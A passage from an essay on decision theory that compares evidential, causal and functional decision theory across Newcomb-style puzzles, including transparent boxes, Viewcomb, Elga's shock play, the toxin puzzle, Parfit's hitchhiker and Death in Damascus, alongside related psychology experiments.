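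A reader of the essay replied that, judging by the numbers, earlier participants weren't thinking this way. If many of them had followed a decision theory they held before the trial, they would have chosen the same ice cream whichever soda they drank, and the match between soda and ice cream would have been much weaker than 90%. The author answered that the soda might influence which theory seems convincing. This is possible, and would make the soda something like Neal's second lesion. But it would be a strange effect for a soda to have, and an agent who thinks it unlikely should treat their own choice as weaker evidence than the 90% suggests.

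The soda also makes EDT's advice change over time, which doesn't happen in the standard problem. Before drinking, an EDT agent would commit to vanilla, worth $501,000 on average against $500,000 for chocolate, because committing gives no evidence about which soda the agent will get. After drinking, an EDT agent who hasn't committed should choose chocolate. The essay denies that this is inconsistent, arguing that the 90% match would hold if all the participants committed in advance. But the match couldn't hold if the trial assigns sodas at random, since half of those committed to vanilla would get the chocolate soda. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor can detect an early commitment to one-boxing and fill the box because of it.

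### Cold water and healthy hearts

People sometimes act to get good news about a type they can't change. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold circulating water. The students lasted 30 or 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). They were then told that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with better health and a longer life. Half were told that people with the healthier heart can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half were told the opposite. None of this was true. After a short ride on an exercise bike, the students put their arms in the water again.

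Participants who had been led to associate endurance with a long life held out for longer than before, and those who had been led to associate it with a short life pulled their arms out sooner. Exercise and practice can't explain this difference, because both groups had the same amount of each.

When the experimenters asked the students whether they had changed their time on purpose, 29 said no and 9 said yes. PsyBlog reports that 60% of those who denied it believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it. In a report by the Stanford University News Service, Tversky described denying to oneself that the change was deliberate as "an essential step" towards concluding that one is in better health.

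This fits the idea of screening off. The students believed that the heart affects how much cold a person can naturally stand. Someone who knows that they held on deliberately has learned about their determination, not their heart, so an EDT agent with this self-knowledge would see no point in enduring the extra cold. Knowing one's reasons doesn't have the same effect in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor tries to forecast choices that people make for reasons, including the wish for good news.

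The comparison between students who denied changing their time and those who admitted it is the weakest part of the evidence. Only nine admitted it, and about two of those thought they had a healthy heart. The experimenters also couldn't assign students to deny or admit it, so students who already felt healthy may have been readier to deny it. Some of the denials may also have been lies. The change in tolerance is better supported, but it shows only that people are drawn to acts that would be good news, not that these acts are rational.

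Researchers disagree about what was going on in the students' minds. The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that a wish to be healthy led them both to change their time and to believe that they weren't doing so, without any intention to deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, object that something in the mind must keep track of the natural limit in order to overshoot it. They propose that one part of the mind chooses acts while another interprets them, and that the first part tries to maximise

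u(x, θ*) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x).

Here x is how long the arm stays in the water, θ is a hidden trait such as sensitivity to cold, and θ* is its actual value. The term u is the discomfort, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that one's trait is θ, and λ is the weight given to that feeling. EDT also uses conditional probabilities like P(θ | x). But the people in this model want the feeling that comes with good news, whereas an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem wants the million and uses the news only to decide how to get it.

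Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people deceive themselves in this way when the situation is unclear enough for them to treat their own action as something they are merely observing. They tested this idea in four dot-tracking experiments. If they are right, a choice between one box and two leaves much less room for self-deception, because people know whether they are taking the second box.

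Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment was closer to Neal's impersonal problem. They told each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student's decision to vote was a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who heard that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect under both. The students had no hidden effort to deny, but the experiment measured only what they said they would do.

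The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy defends such choices as a second form of rationality, according to the Stanford report, and compares them with the conduct of early Calvinists. They believed that God had chosen some people for salvation at birth and that nothing they did could change this, yet they did good works as a sign of being chosen. Even under EDT, this makes sense only if doing the works is evidence of being chosen. It would be evidence if only the chosen did good works, whatever their motive. But if the chosen do them out of love and others can imitate them out of fear, believers who know they are acting out of fear get no evidence from their works that they are chosen.

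## Choosing after a reward or punishment has already been given

An agent who is certain of their own type learns nothing more about the opaque box by choosing, and neither does an agent who can see inside it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor still makes its forecast and sets the prizes in advance, but before choosing, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other.

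### Two transparent boxes

CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, for the same reason as before. EDT now recommends this too. An agent who sees the million dollars assigns it a probability of 1 whichever choice they make, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. If the agent sees that the second box is empty, one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

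FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is visible and taking it when the other box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues trace this advice to a feature called updatelessness: the agent picks the best rule for responding to either sight, judged as if they had not yet looked. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and that it is right 99% of the time. An agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 in that case averages

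0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

because they still take the $1,000 if the other box turns out to be empty. An agent whose rule is always to take both averages

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't require FDT's special kind of dependence. Agents who use CDT or EDT to choose a policy also leave it behind if they ignore what they see while choosing. A version of FDT that took the visible million into account would take both boxes.

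Taking the extra $1,000 has intuitive appeal because the million is in plain view, nobody will remove it, and leaving the $1,000 achieves nothing. A defender of FDT replies that agents who would take it rarely see a full box. Of 1,000 agents who would leave the $1,000, about 990 find the million, compared with about 10 of every 1,000 who would take both. Agents who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than others who see the million, but across all agents who enter the room, those who follow FDT are $979,010 richer on average.

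This is awkward for evidentialists who taunt two-boxers about money, because followers of FDT can taunt them in the same words. Lewis proved that no predictor can make followers of EDT poor by richly pre-rewarding the choice they consider irrational, but his proof doesn't cover agents who can see the prize. An evidentialist can reply, as Gallow's Erica did about Fred, that people who see different things in the boxes face different choices. But two-boxers make a similar complaint about the standard problem, that it is unfair to compare people who had different amounts of money in front of them.

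Followers of EDT and CDT would both commit to leaving the $1,000 if they were offered the chance before the examination. MacDermott and colleagues point out that agents can get the same result without the offer, by acting as they would have committed to act. A person who can already see the million may still ask why they should give up $1,000 to keep a promise they never made.

### An agent who does the opposite

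Transparent boxes also reveal the prediction, so an agent can try to contradict it. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if it expects two-boxing. An agent can respond to what they see in four ways.

| Agent's rule | Predictor expects one box, so the box is full | Predictor expects two boxes, so the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box** | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
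| **Always take both** | Forecast wrong | Forecast right |
| **Take one if full, both if empty** | Forecast right | Forecast right |
| **Take both if full, one if empty** | Forecast wrong | Forecast wrong |

No forecast can be right about an agent who takes both boxes when the million is there and only one when it is missing. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only one. The predictor can fail even if it understands the agent perfectly, because revealing the forecast changes what the agent does.

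The story therefore can't include both this agent and a predictor who is accurate about everyone. Some philosophers forbid such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the second box full. An agent who always does the opposite of what was predicted would then take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent sees this, takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast was about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent never saw one.

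The same change settles what happens to an agent who takes one box if the second box is full and both if it is empty. In the first version, whichever forecast the predictor makes about this agent comes true, so a perfectly accurate predictor could leave the box empty every time. In the revised version, an accurate predictor has to fill it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that an accurate forecast has to depend on the agent's rule for responding to what they see. If it depended on the act itself, the forecast would influence the act that determined it, and the two could contradict each other.

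### Paying not to look

If seeing the contents changes what EDT recommends, an EDT agent may prefer not to see them. Wells shows how strong this preference can be with a game called Viewcomb. It is the same as the standard problem, except that before choosing, the agent may either look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking.

An EDT agent who looks will take both boxes, whatever is there. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so at 90% accuracy looking is worth $101,000. An agent who pays will take one box, which is worth $900,000 before the fee. The agent should therefore pay anything up to

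$900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000

to avoid a free look. With an accuracy of r, the limit is $2,000,000r − $1,001,000, which is $199,000 at 60% and $979,000 at 99%. A CDT agent looks, since looking is free, and takes both boxes as they would have done anyway.

Wells rejects EDT but doesn't think Viewcomb refutes it, even though spending $799,000 on a blindfold seems absurd. If the fee is $1,000, for example, evidentialists who pay it still average $899,000, while causalists average $101,000, so causalists can't use the game to argue that evidentialists end up poorer. The richest players pay no fee and average $900,000. They look and then take one box, even if it is empty. Wells thinks their choice is insane and attributes their wealth to the predictor, who gives such people full boxes. Followers of FDT would object to the word "insane", since they would also take one box when they see that it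 is full.

Viewcomb proves that EDT can put a negative value on free and accurate information. This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that it is always rational to make a free observation before choosing. The reasoning is that an agent who has looked can still do whatever they would have done without looking, and may find something better to do. The theorem assumes that observing does not affect anything that determines how well the acts turn out. Looking has no such effect in Viewcomb, but for an EDT agent it is evidence about whether the million is there. The agent's probability for the million is 0.9 if they pay and 0.1 if they look.

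Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem isn't as obvious as it sounds, using examples without predictors. In one, an unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. The agent can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, each bet is worth only 50 cents, so the agent should buy neither. But if the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the bet on "even" now looks worth 67 cents. The agent buys it and loses. This happens wherever the hand points, so an agent who knows all this should refuse to look.

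This example relies on a disputed view about perception. The agent sees something that supports "52, 53 or 54" but can't tell that this is exactly what they have seen. If they could, they could work out that the hand points to 53. Viewcomb involves no such uncertainty, because the agent either sees a million dollars or doesn't. Ahmed and Salow therefore weaken the general complaint that refusing free information must be irrational, but they do not explain why an EDT agent should refuse it here.

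Their replacement for Good's theorem suggests a better explanation, which is that the agent in Viewcomb pays to avoid their own later choice. They hold that it is always rational to make one's act depend on the answer to a question when this costs nothing, as long as the options include doing the same thing whatever the answer is. An EDT agent can accept that. If a machine looked in the box and followed written instructions, the agent would tell it to take one box in either case and would pay nothing to keep it from looking.

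Isaacs and Levinstein say much the same about a nearly identical game, Optional Newcomb, in which the agent pays $1 to keep the experimenters from revealing the contents. They think this is less damaging to EDT than their kidnapping case, because the dollar stops the agent from later doing something the agent already considers a mistake. No later decision depends on the payment in the kidnapping case, where John pays only to make the red light less worrying.

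Viewcomb poses a further problem for EDT because an EDT agent who could guarantee that they would look and then take one box would do so, even though taking one box after looking is irrational according to EDT. Wells notes that the agent expects to stay rational, forget nothing and keep the same values, so the usual reasons for wanting to bind oneself in advance don't apply. Yudkowsky and Soares complained that a CDT agent would not endorse using CDT, and in Viewcomb an EDT agent would not endorse using EDT either.

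### Twenty shocks last week

Elga's (2020) one-act play *Newcomb University* replaces the prizes with electric shocks. Professor Evidentia wants her visitor, Ms Neutra, to suffer as few shocks as possible. Last week, a device on the ceiling scanned their brains to predict whether the professor would shock the visitor today. If it predicted a shock, it left the visitor alone. If it predicted no shock, it made sure that she received twenty last week, each as painful as one from the professor's stun gun. The professor doesn't know which of these happened.

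| | Device predicted a shock today | Device predicted no shock today |
|---|---|---|
| **Professor shocks the visitor** | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
| **Professor refrains** | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Evidentia takes out the stun gun. Elga calls the device an excellent predictor without giving a figure, but suppose it is right 90% of the time whether or not she shocks the visitor. If she does, the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 shocks. If she refrains, it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Under EDT, she should shock the visitor as long as the device is right more than 52.5% of the time. Under CDT, she should put the gun down, because the shock adds one to the visitor's total whatever happened last week.

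Elga supposes that twenty shocks have severe long-term effects, so the visitor would rather be about to receive one shock than have already received twenty. This addresses the possible explanation that the professor's reasoning sounds wrong because most people care less about past pain than future pain.

Neutra remembers what happened last week and offers to tell Evidentia, who puts her fingers in her ears and sings, because either answer would stop her from giving a shock. If she learned that there had been no shocks, she would see herself as choosing between a total of none and a total of one. If she learned that there had been twenty, she would see herself as choosing between twenty and twenty-one. Under EDT she should refrain in both cases. But the device would probably have foreseen that and delivered the twenty shocks, so she thinks she must not find out, for the visitor's sake. Elga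 adds that under EDT she should even inflict a small extra punishment, which corresponds to the fee in Viewcomb, if that were the only way to keep Neutra quiet.

Before offering to say what happened last week, Neutra makes a more general argument. She and the professor both want to minimise her shocks, but she remembers last week and the professor knows nothing about it. She doesn't want to be shocked, and learning everything relevant that the professor knows wouldn't change that. People usually defer to someone with the same goals and better information. Evidentia doesn't need to hear what happened to know that anyone who remembered it would tell her to stop.

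An evidentialist can reply that Neutra would object to the shock whatever had happened last week, so her objection gives the professor no information about it. That is true, so Evidentia can ignore the advice without contradicting herself. But it is still odd for her to act for her visitor's good in a way that every fully informed friend of the visitor would oppose. This objection to EDT seems stronger than the ones based on money because it doesn't compare people who had different opportunities.

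Elga then reverses the roles. An administrator announces that the device scanned Neutra by mistake and predicted whether she would shock Evidentia. Neutra reluctantly accepts the professor's reasoning and picks up the gun. Evidentia, who remembers her own week, now hopes that Neutra will act irrationally or unkindly and refrain. This is consistent under EDT, since each judges by her own evidence, but it means two people who want exactly the same thing for Evidentia can disagree about whether to shock her, even after each understands the other's reasoning.

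### The electrical outlets

In the play's first scene, a causal decision theorist called Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether they will touch it, and chooses one of two programs. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them when they do, or gives them a slightly worse shock from a distance if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it.

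| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| **Person touches the outlet** | Ordinary shock | Melody |
| **Person doesn't touch it** | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in both columns, so Causey touches every outlet he passes, and each one shocks him. As far as he knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or received the worse shock. The first-year students haven't taken his course on causal decision theory yet, so they walk by unharmed. Neutra hears how the outlets work, declines to touch one and isn't shocked either.

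A causal decision theorist can say that Causey never had a painless option, because the outlet had already identified him as someone who would touch it. He would be better off becoming a different kind of person or finding a job in another building. Failing to do either is a fault in how he runs his life, but it doesn't make choosing the milder of two shocks a mistake.

Neutra concludes that both professors are irrational. Elga denies that this position is stable, because the two cases have the same structure. In each, one act is better whatever the device predicted, and the device causes serious harm if it predicts that act. Touching the outlet and sparing the visitor correspond to taking two boxes, while walking past the outlet and shocking the visitor correspond to taking one. Anyone who thinks Causey should not touch the outlet therefore seems committed to approving of Evidentia, and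 anyone who thinks Evidentia should not shock the visitor seems committed to approving of Causey.

Elga suspects that the details of at least one of the cases mislead readers. Readers are supposed to trust the professors' descriptions, but they may suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the device on the ceiling is an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors also suspected this strongly enough, they should stop according to both EDT and CDT.

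The suspicion explains the reaction to Causey much better than the reaction to Evidentia. Suppose the worse shock hurts 10% more than the ordinary one, and Causey is sure that a special outlet would have predicted his touch. Touching then spares him a tenth of an ordinary shock if the outlet is special and gives him a full one if it isn't. Even under CDT, he should keep his hands away if he thinks the chance that the outlet is ordinary is more than one in eleven. Evidentia would need far more doubt to hold back. If a genuine device is 90% accurate, shocking the visitor lowers the expected number of shocks last week by 16 but adds one today. Under EDT, she should go ahead unless she is at least 93.75% sure that the device is a smoke detector.

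Something else must explain why her behaviour seems so cruel. Elga says readers may be seeing the scene from the viewpoint of Neutra, who remembers last week. Everyone agrees that a person with that memory should refrain, so her behaviour may seem cruel only because readers find it hard to imagine not knowing what Neutra knows.

### The elect and the tempted

A Calvinist who resists temptation to get evidence of being elect is in much the same position as Evidentia. According to Gallow, Calvinists face a kind of Newcomb problem with each new temptation, because resisting makes it more likely that they are among those God has already chosen. The pleasure they give up corresponds to the $1,000, and heaven to the million. If pleasure and salvation are all that matter, CDT recommends giving in.

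José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection that Gallow reviews, denies that such choices are Newcomb problems, though he doesn't deny that people face them. He thinks that in realistic cases people can gather all the readily available information about the past decision before they act. They then learn nothing more about it from acting, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

A believer's record of past temptations is information of this kind, but even a long record may leave the next act as further evidence of election. Suppose that the elect resist 90% of temptations and everybody else resists half, that each occasion is independent of the others, and that a believer starts out thinking election as likely as not. After resisting ten times, the believer should be about 99.7% confident of being chosen. Resisting an eleventh time raises that to about 99.8%, and giving in lowers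 it to about 98.6%. The act still shifts the probability of heaven by more than one percentage point, so EDT recommends resisting to someone who values heaven a thousand times as much as the pleasure.

If this believer read God's list, EDT would no longer give them that reason to resist. Nothing they did would change whether they were chosen or damned, so they might as well enjoy themselves. Like Evidentia, an EDT agent who cared only about pleasure and salvation would therefore have a reason not to read the list.

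Elga's device forecasts an act and responds to the forecast, whereas God's choice may itself give the elect the strength to resist. If so, resisting is an effect of election, and the case is closer to the smoking lesion. This doesn't change the EDT calculation, but it matters under FDT, which recommends resisting only if God's decision depended on a model of how the believer decides.

### The toxin

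Some benefits arrive before the act they are meant to secure, as in the toxin puzzle, which Burgess compared with Newcomb's problem. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a brain scanner checks at midnight whether a person intends to drink a toxin. If they intend to, a billionaire's payment of a million dollars is in their account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking.

The scanner reads the person's intention at midnight and does not predict whether they will drink the toxin. If they sincerely intend to drink it and later don't, the reading is still correct, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem who acts against their type makes a correctly reasoned prediction turn out wrong. The contract allows the change of mind, so the person keeps the million without the day of illness.

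Kavka's reader tries several ways of getting the money. Planning to form the intention to drink and then change their mind fails, because that is already a plan not to drink. The reader could promise someone who would never release them that they will drink, sign a legal agreement to give everything they own to their least favourite political party if they don't, or hire a hitman to kill them if they don't. These would work, but the contract rules out all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. By midnight the reader is muttering "I will drink that toxin" repeatedly, but saying this isn't the same as intending to drink it.

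Kavka argues that an intention is difficult to form at will because it is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, so a person can't form one just by wanting to. He says beliefs depend on evidence in the same way.

EDT doesn't help the reader intend to drink the toxin. The reader hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank, but learns that they are the first to receive it or, in another version of the story, that past winners drank less often than past losers. In that second version, drinking would be evidence of having lost, as well as unpleasant. Even if every past winner had drunk and every past loser had not, that wouldn't be enough, because the reader will know from their bank balance whether they won before they choose in the afternoon. Drinking will then be like leaving the $1,000 beside a transparent box, and EDT and CDT will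 both imply that they shouldn't do it. Readers who can foresee this at midnight will struggle to intend to drink.

If the scanner reads the procedure that will later decide whether to drink, FDT recommends drinking, because a procedure that outputs drinking earns the money. A follower of FDT can more easily form the intention to drink because they expect to do it. Gauthier reached a similar verdict with a different argument, that once someone has sincerely formed the intention, the rational act is the best one compatible with it. On both views, a day of illness with $1,000,000 is better than good health without it. Kavka would answer that by the afternoon drinking can no longer affect the money, so the choice is only between illness and health.

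### The hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a great reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He therefore knows that he wouldn't pay, so he can't promise convincingly that he will, and he remains in the desert.

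Academian and Heighn use an adapted version of the story in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. The stranded person is about to die of thirst, and the driver is perfectly selfish and very good at reading faces. They compare this version to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The rescue corresponds to the $1,000,000 and the fare to the $1,000, and a person who has reached town already knows that the rescue took place.

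CDT therefore recommends not paying, since refusing can't undo the rescue. EDT agrees, because not paying is no longer evidence of having been left behind. FDT recommends paying. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000. If the driver judges faces correctly with probability r, the expected value is r × $999,000 for a person who would pay and (1 − r) × $1,000,000 for a person who wouldn't. Being someone who would pay is better if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. At 60%, the expected values are $599,400 for a person who would pay and $400,000 for a person who wouldn't.

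Many people who would take both transparent boxes still think that the hitchhiker should pay. This is weak support for FDT, because the hitchhiker has made a promise and owes the driver their life. A causal decision theorist who cares about honesty or gratitude has a reason to pay that doesn't involve prediction, and a driver who can see this will offer the lift. The toxin puzzle is a better test because the billionaire doesn't want the toxin drunk and loses nothing if nobody drinks it. It is much harder to feel that one ought to drink the toxin.

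Parfit thought that keeping the promise to pay would be irrational under the theory that people should do what is best for themselves. He also thought the theory implies that the stranded driver should become someone who keeps his promises, if he can. If he can't do so while he believes the theory, it may imply that he should believe a different one.

To show that such advice can be sound, Parfit describes a robber who enters a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill them all anyway. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats and torture no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, even though what the man says and does under the drug's influence is still crazy.

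Parfit's drug example refutes the principle that if it is rational to acquire and keep a motive, it must be rational to act on it. It doesn't show that paying the driver is irrational, since somebody who keeps a promise can give reasons for doing so, whereas the drugged man can't make sense of what he is doing. A defender of FDT can accept Parfit's verdict on the drug and still hold that the hitchhiker's case is different.

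### Knowing the other side's move

EDT's recommendation changes when the agent learns what has already happened, even if the agent would act the same way whatever they learned. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. In Shafir and Tversky (1992), *Thinking through uncertainty*, participants played prisoner's dilemma games in which they could cooperate or compete. They only sometimes knew the other player's move before making their own.

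| What the participant knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The other player had competed** | 3% |
| **The other player had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the other player's move** | 37% |

If participants who didn't know the other player's move had done what they would have done on learning it, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated. The actual figure was more than twice the upper limit. Many people therefore competed when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which anyone who would prefer an option after learning that an event happened, and also after learning that it didn't, should prefer it before finding out.

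A companion paper, Tversky and Shafir (1992), *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggests why. People may have one reason for choosing an option if an event happened and a different reason if it didn't. While they don't know whether it happened, neither reason clearly applies, and they are often reluctant to think through each possibility. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might compete against a cooperator to gain more and against a competitor to avoid being exploited. Shafir and Tversky interpret choices in Newcomb's problem the same way, including those of the 65% who took one box in their experiment.

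An evidentialist could interpret the results differently. A player who thinks that the other person reasons as they do can treat their own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate too. That evidence disappears once they know the other's move, so EDT recommends the change from cooperating to competing. The percentages don't show whether players were following EDT or hadn't thought about each case. A better test would be to ask players who don't know the other's move what they would do against each possible move, and then let them choose again. Those who merely hadn't thought it through should switch to competing, while those following EDT should keep cooperating, just as Evidentia still reaches for the stun gun after studying both columns of her table.

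## Problems in which only acting against the prediction pays

In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor expected, so CDT's advice doesn't depend on what the agent thinks was predicted. When the prize goes only to people whom the predictor gets wrong, CDT's advice does depend on that belief.

### Two doors

In one round of Gallow's imaginary game show, contestants choose between a black door and a white door. The predictor has put $100 behind the door it expects the contestant not to choose. It is right 80% of the time whichever door the contestant chooses, so contestants find the money only 20% of the time.

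EDT values each door at 0.2 × $100 = $20 and is indifferent between them. Under CDT, the values depend on how likely the contestant thinks they are to choose each door. If b is their probability of choosing black, the money is behind the white door with probability 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6b. So

U(white) = $20 + $60b

U(black) = $80 − $60b

A contestant who is equally likely to choose either door values each at $50. If the contestant is 60% likely to choose black, they value white at $56 and black at $44. If they are certain to choose black, they value white at $80 and black at $20. Leaning towards white has the opposite effect, so a contestant who favours either door values the other more highly.

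Gibbard and Harper made the same point in 1978 with a story called Death in Damascus. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) analyses a version in which Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already written down in his appointment book the city where he expects her to be, and he predicts reliably. Survival is worth 10 units to her, and fleeing subtracts 1.

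| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Tereza stays** | 0 | 10 |
| **Tereza flees** | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing, so EDT recommends staying and saving the fare. Under CDT, the two acts are equally good when she thinks Death is 45% likely to be in Aleppo. If she then leans further towards either act, she thinks it more likely that Death has predicted that act, and the other one looks better.

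Self-knowledge doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree in these problems. In Huttegger's model, an EDT agent keeps deliberating until the act is no longer evidence about the forecast, and ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan shows that in Death in Damascus the result depends on how the act stops being evidence. In the version Khan finds most plausible, the probability that Death is in Aleppo starts at 1% if Tereza stays and 99% if she flees, and the two probabilities move towards each other at the same rate until they meet at 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so an EDT agent becomes certain of staying, while a CDT agent remains undecided.

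### Deliberating until neither act looks better

Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which agents lean further towards whichever act currently looks better, also works with CDT. One such rule multiplies the probability of each act by its current value and divides by the average value of all the acts, weighted by their probabilities. If a contestant starts out 60% likely to choose the black door, that door is worth $44 and the average value is $48.80, so the new probability is 0.6 × 44 / 48.8, or about 54%. Further rounds bring it to 52% and then 51%. At 50%, both doors are worth $50 and the probabilities stop changing, so this is an equilibrium. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule takes a CDT agent all the way to two-boxing, because two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

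Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both defend versions of CDT that use such equilibria. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, argues that under CDT, agents evaluate their acts at each moment but need not act on every evaluation straight away. They should first take into account all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, which in the door game includes evidence about their own leanings. A contestant who is 60% likely to choose black and notices that white looks better has learned something about what they will do, and so about where the money is.

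Joyce also requires agents to be confident that they will do whatever they currently think best. Somebody who prefers white only because they think they will probably choose black can't have this confidence. At equilibrium, both requirements hold. The agent may then pick a door, which for Joyce means selecting one without judging it better than the other. They will regret the pick, because choosing either door suggests that the money is behind the other. Joyce replies that regret is no objection when every option would bring it.

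But the predictor may have foreseen the pick as well. In Gallow's dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe expects to average $50 by staying evenly divided and then picking. Erica, the one-boxer, points out that the producers don't allow coins or dice, so something in Chloe's brain must break the tie, and the predictor has scanned her brain. If its forecasts are 80% reliable, Chloe will pick the black door in only 20% of the rounds when the money is there, and she will average $20. She could expect $50 only if her picks were unpredictable, and under the rules they are predictable.

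Erica presses the point with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y and is otherwise empty, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If x is the probability of taking X, CDT values X at $90 − $80x. This equals the $20 in Y when x is 7/8, so at equilibrium Chloe takes X seven times out of eight. She averages

7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25,

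while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20.

This is harder for Chloe to dismiss than the taunt about Newcomb's problem, where she could say that she took all the money in front of her. Here she would have earned more by always taking Y, even in the rounds she actually faced. She gives up the equilibrium proposal and says instead that a choice is irrational if it wastes more money than the alternative would. In the door game, choosing either door wastes an average of $60 that the other would have brought, so both are permissible. With the envelopes, taking X wastes $10 on average and taking Y wastes $70, so she should always take X, even though this brings her $10 per round and Erica $20. Chloe accepts that rational players can end up poorer, but following her advice now means regularly betting on a mistake that they expect the predictor not to make.

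### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Suppose the producers sell contestants the use of a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. Letting the coin choose the door gives an even chance of the $100, so using the coin is worth $50. An EDT agent, who values each door at $20, will pay up to $30 for it. A CDT agent at equilibrium already values each door at $50 and will pay nothing, even though it averages $20 if the predictor can foresee its picks.

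Ahmed devised a case of this kind as a counterexample to CDT, in which someone facing Death in Damascus can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. In the version in Gallow's review, the agent must drink one of two vials. An evil genius who is right 60% of the time has put poison in the vial she expects the agent to drink and water in the other. For a small fee, the agent can let a coin decide. If the genius predicted this, she tossed her own coin to place the poison. Paying therefore lowers the chance of death from 60% to 50%, but under CDT the agent should not pay. Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and use the case to motivate FDT. If the predictor models the agent's procedure, FDT gives the same values as EDT, so the agent should pay under both.

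Joyce defends CDT by distinguishing two decisions. In the first, the agent chooses between the left vial, the right vial and the coin. In the second, the agent decides whether to use the coin and, if not, picks a vial later. According to Gallow, Joyce agrees that the agent should pay in the second case. When the agent decides about the coin, picking a vial is a future event that refusing the coin would cause, and it has a 60% chance of ending in death. In the first case, each vial is a separate option, with no general option of picking, and an undecided agent thinks each vial is 50% likely to contain poison. Joyce suggests that people who feel drawn to pay are confusing these two decisions.

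Gallow, a self-described lapsed causal decision theorist, finds the defence compelling but still has reservations. While the agent is deliberating, the pick is in the future and biased towards poison, whether it comes at once or after another round of deliberation, so it is hard to see why the timing should matter. Joyce can say that the vial the agent won't pick is only 40% likely to contain poison. But the agent can't use this, because whichever vial they settle on becomes the one that is 60% likely to kill them.

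*Frustration and Delay* uses the same difference between present and future choices to make a CDT agent turn down free money. Suppose a brain scan has already predicted which of two boxes the agent will eventually take, and $1,000,000 is in the other box. The agent can take either box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between them in five minutes. An undecided CDT agent values choosing now at about $500,000, but expects to choose the wrong box later because the scan will have predicted that choice. The agent therefore refuses the $1,000 and will probably choose the wrong box anyway.

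### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which an act is evidence of the agent's type, and the type determines the act's outcome. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks pressing it would be irrational.

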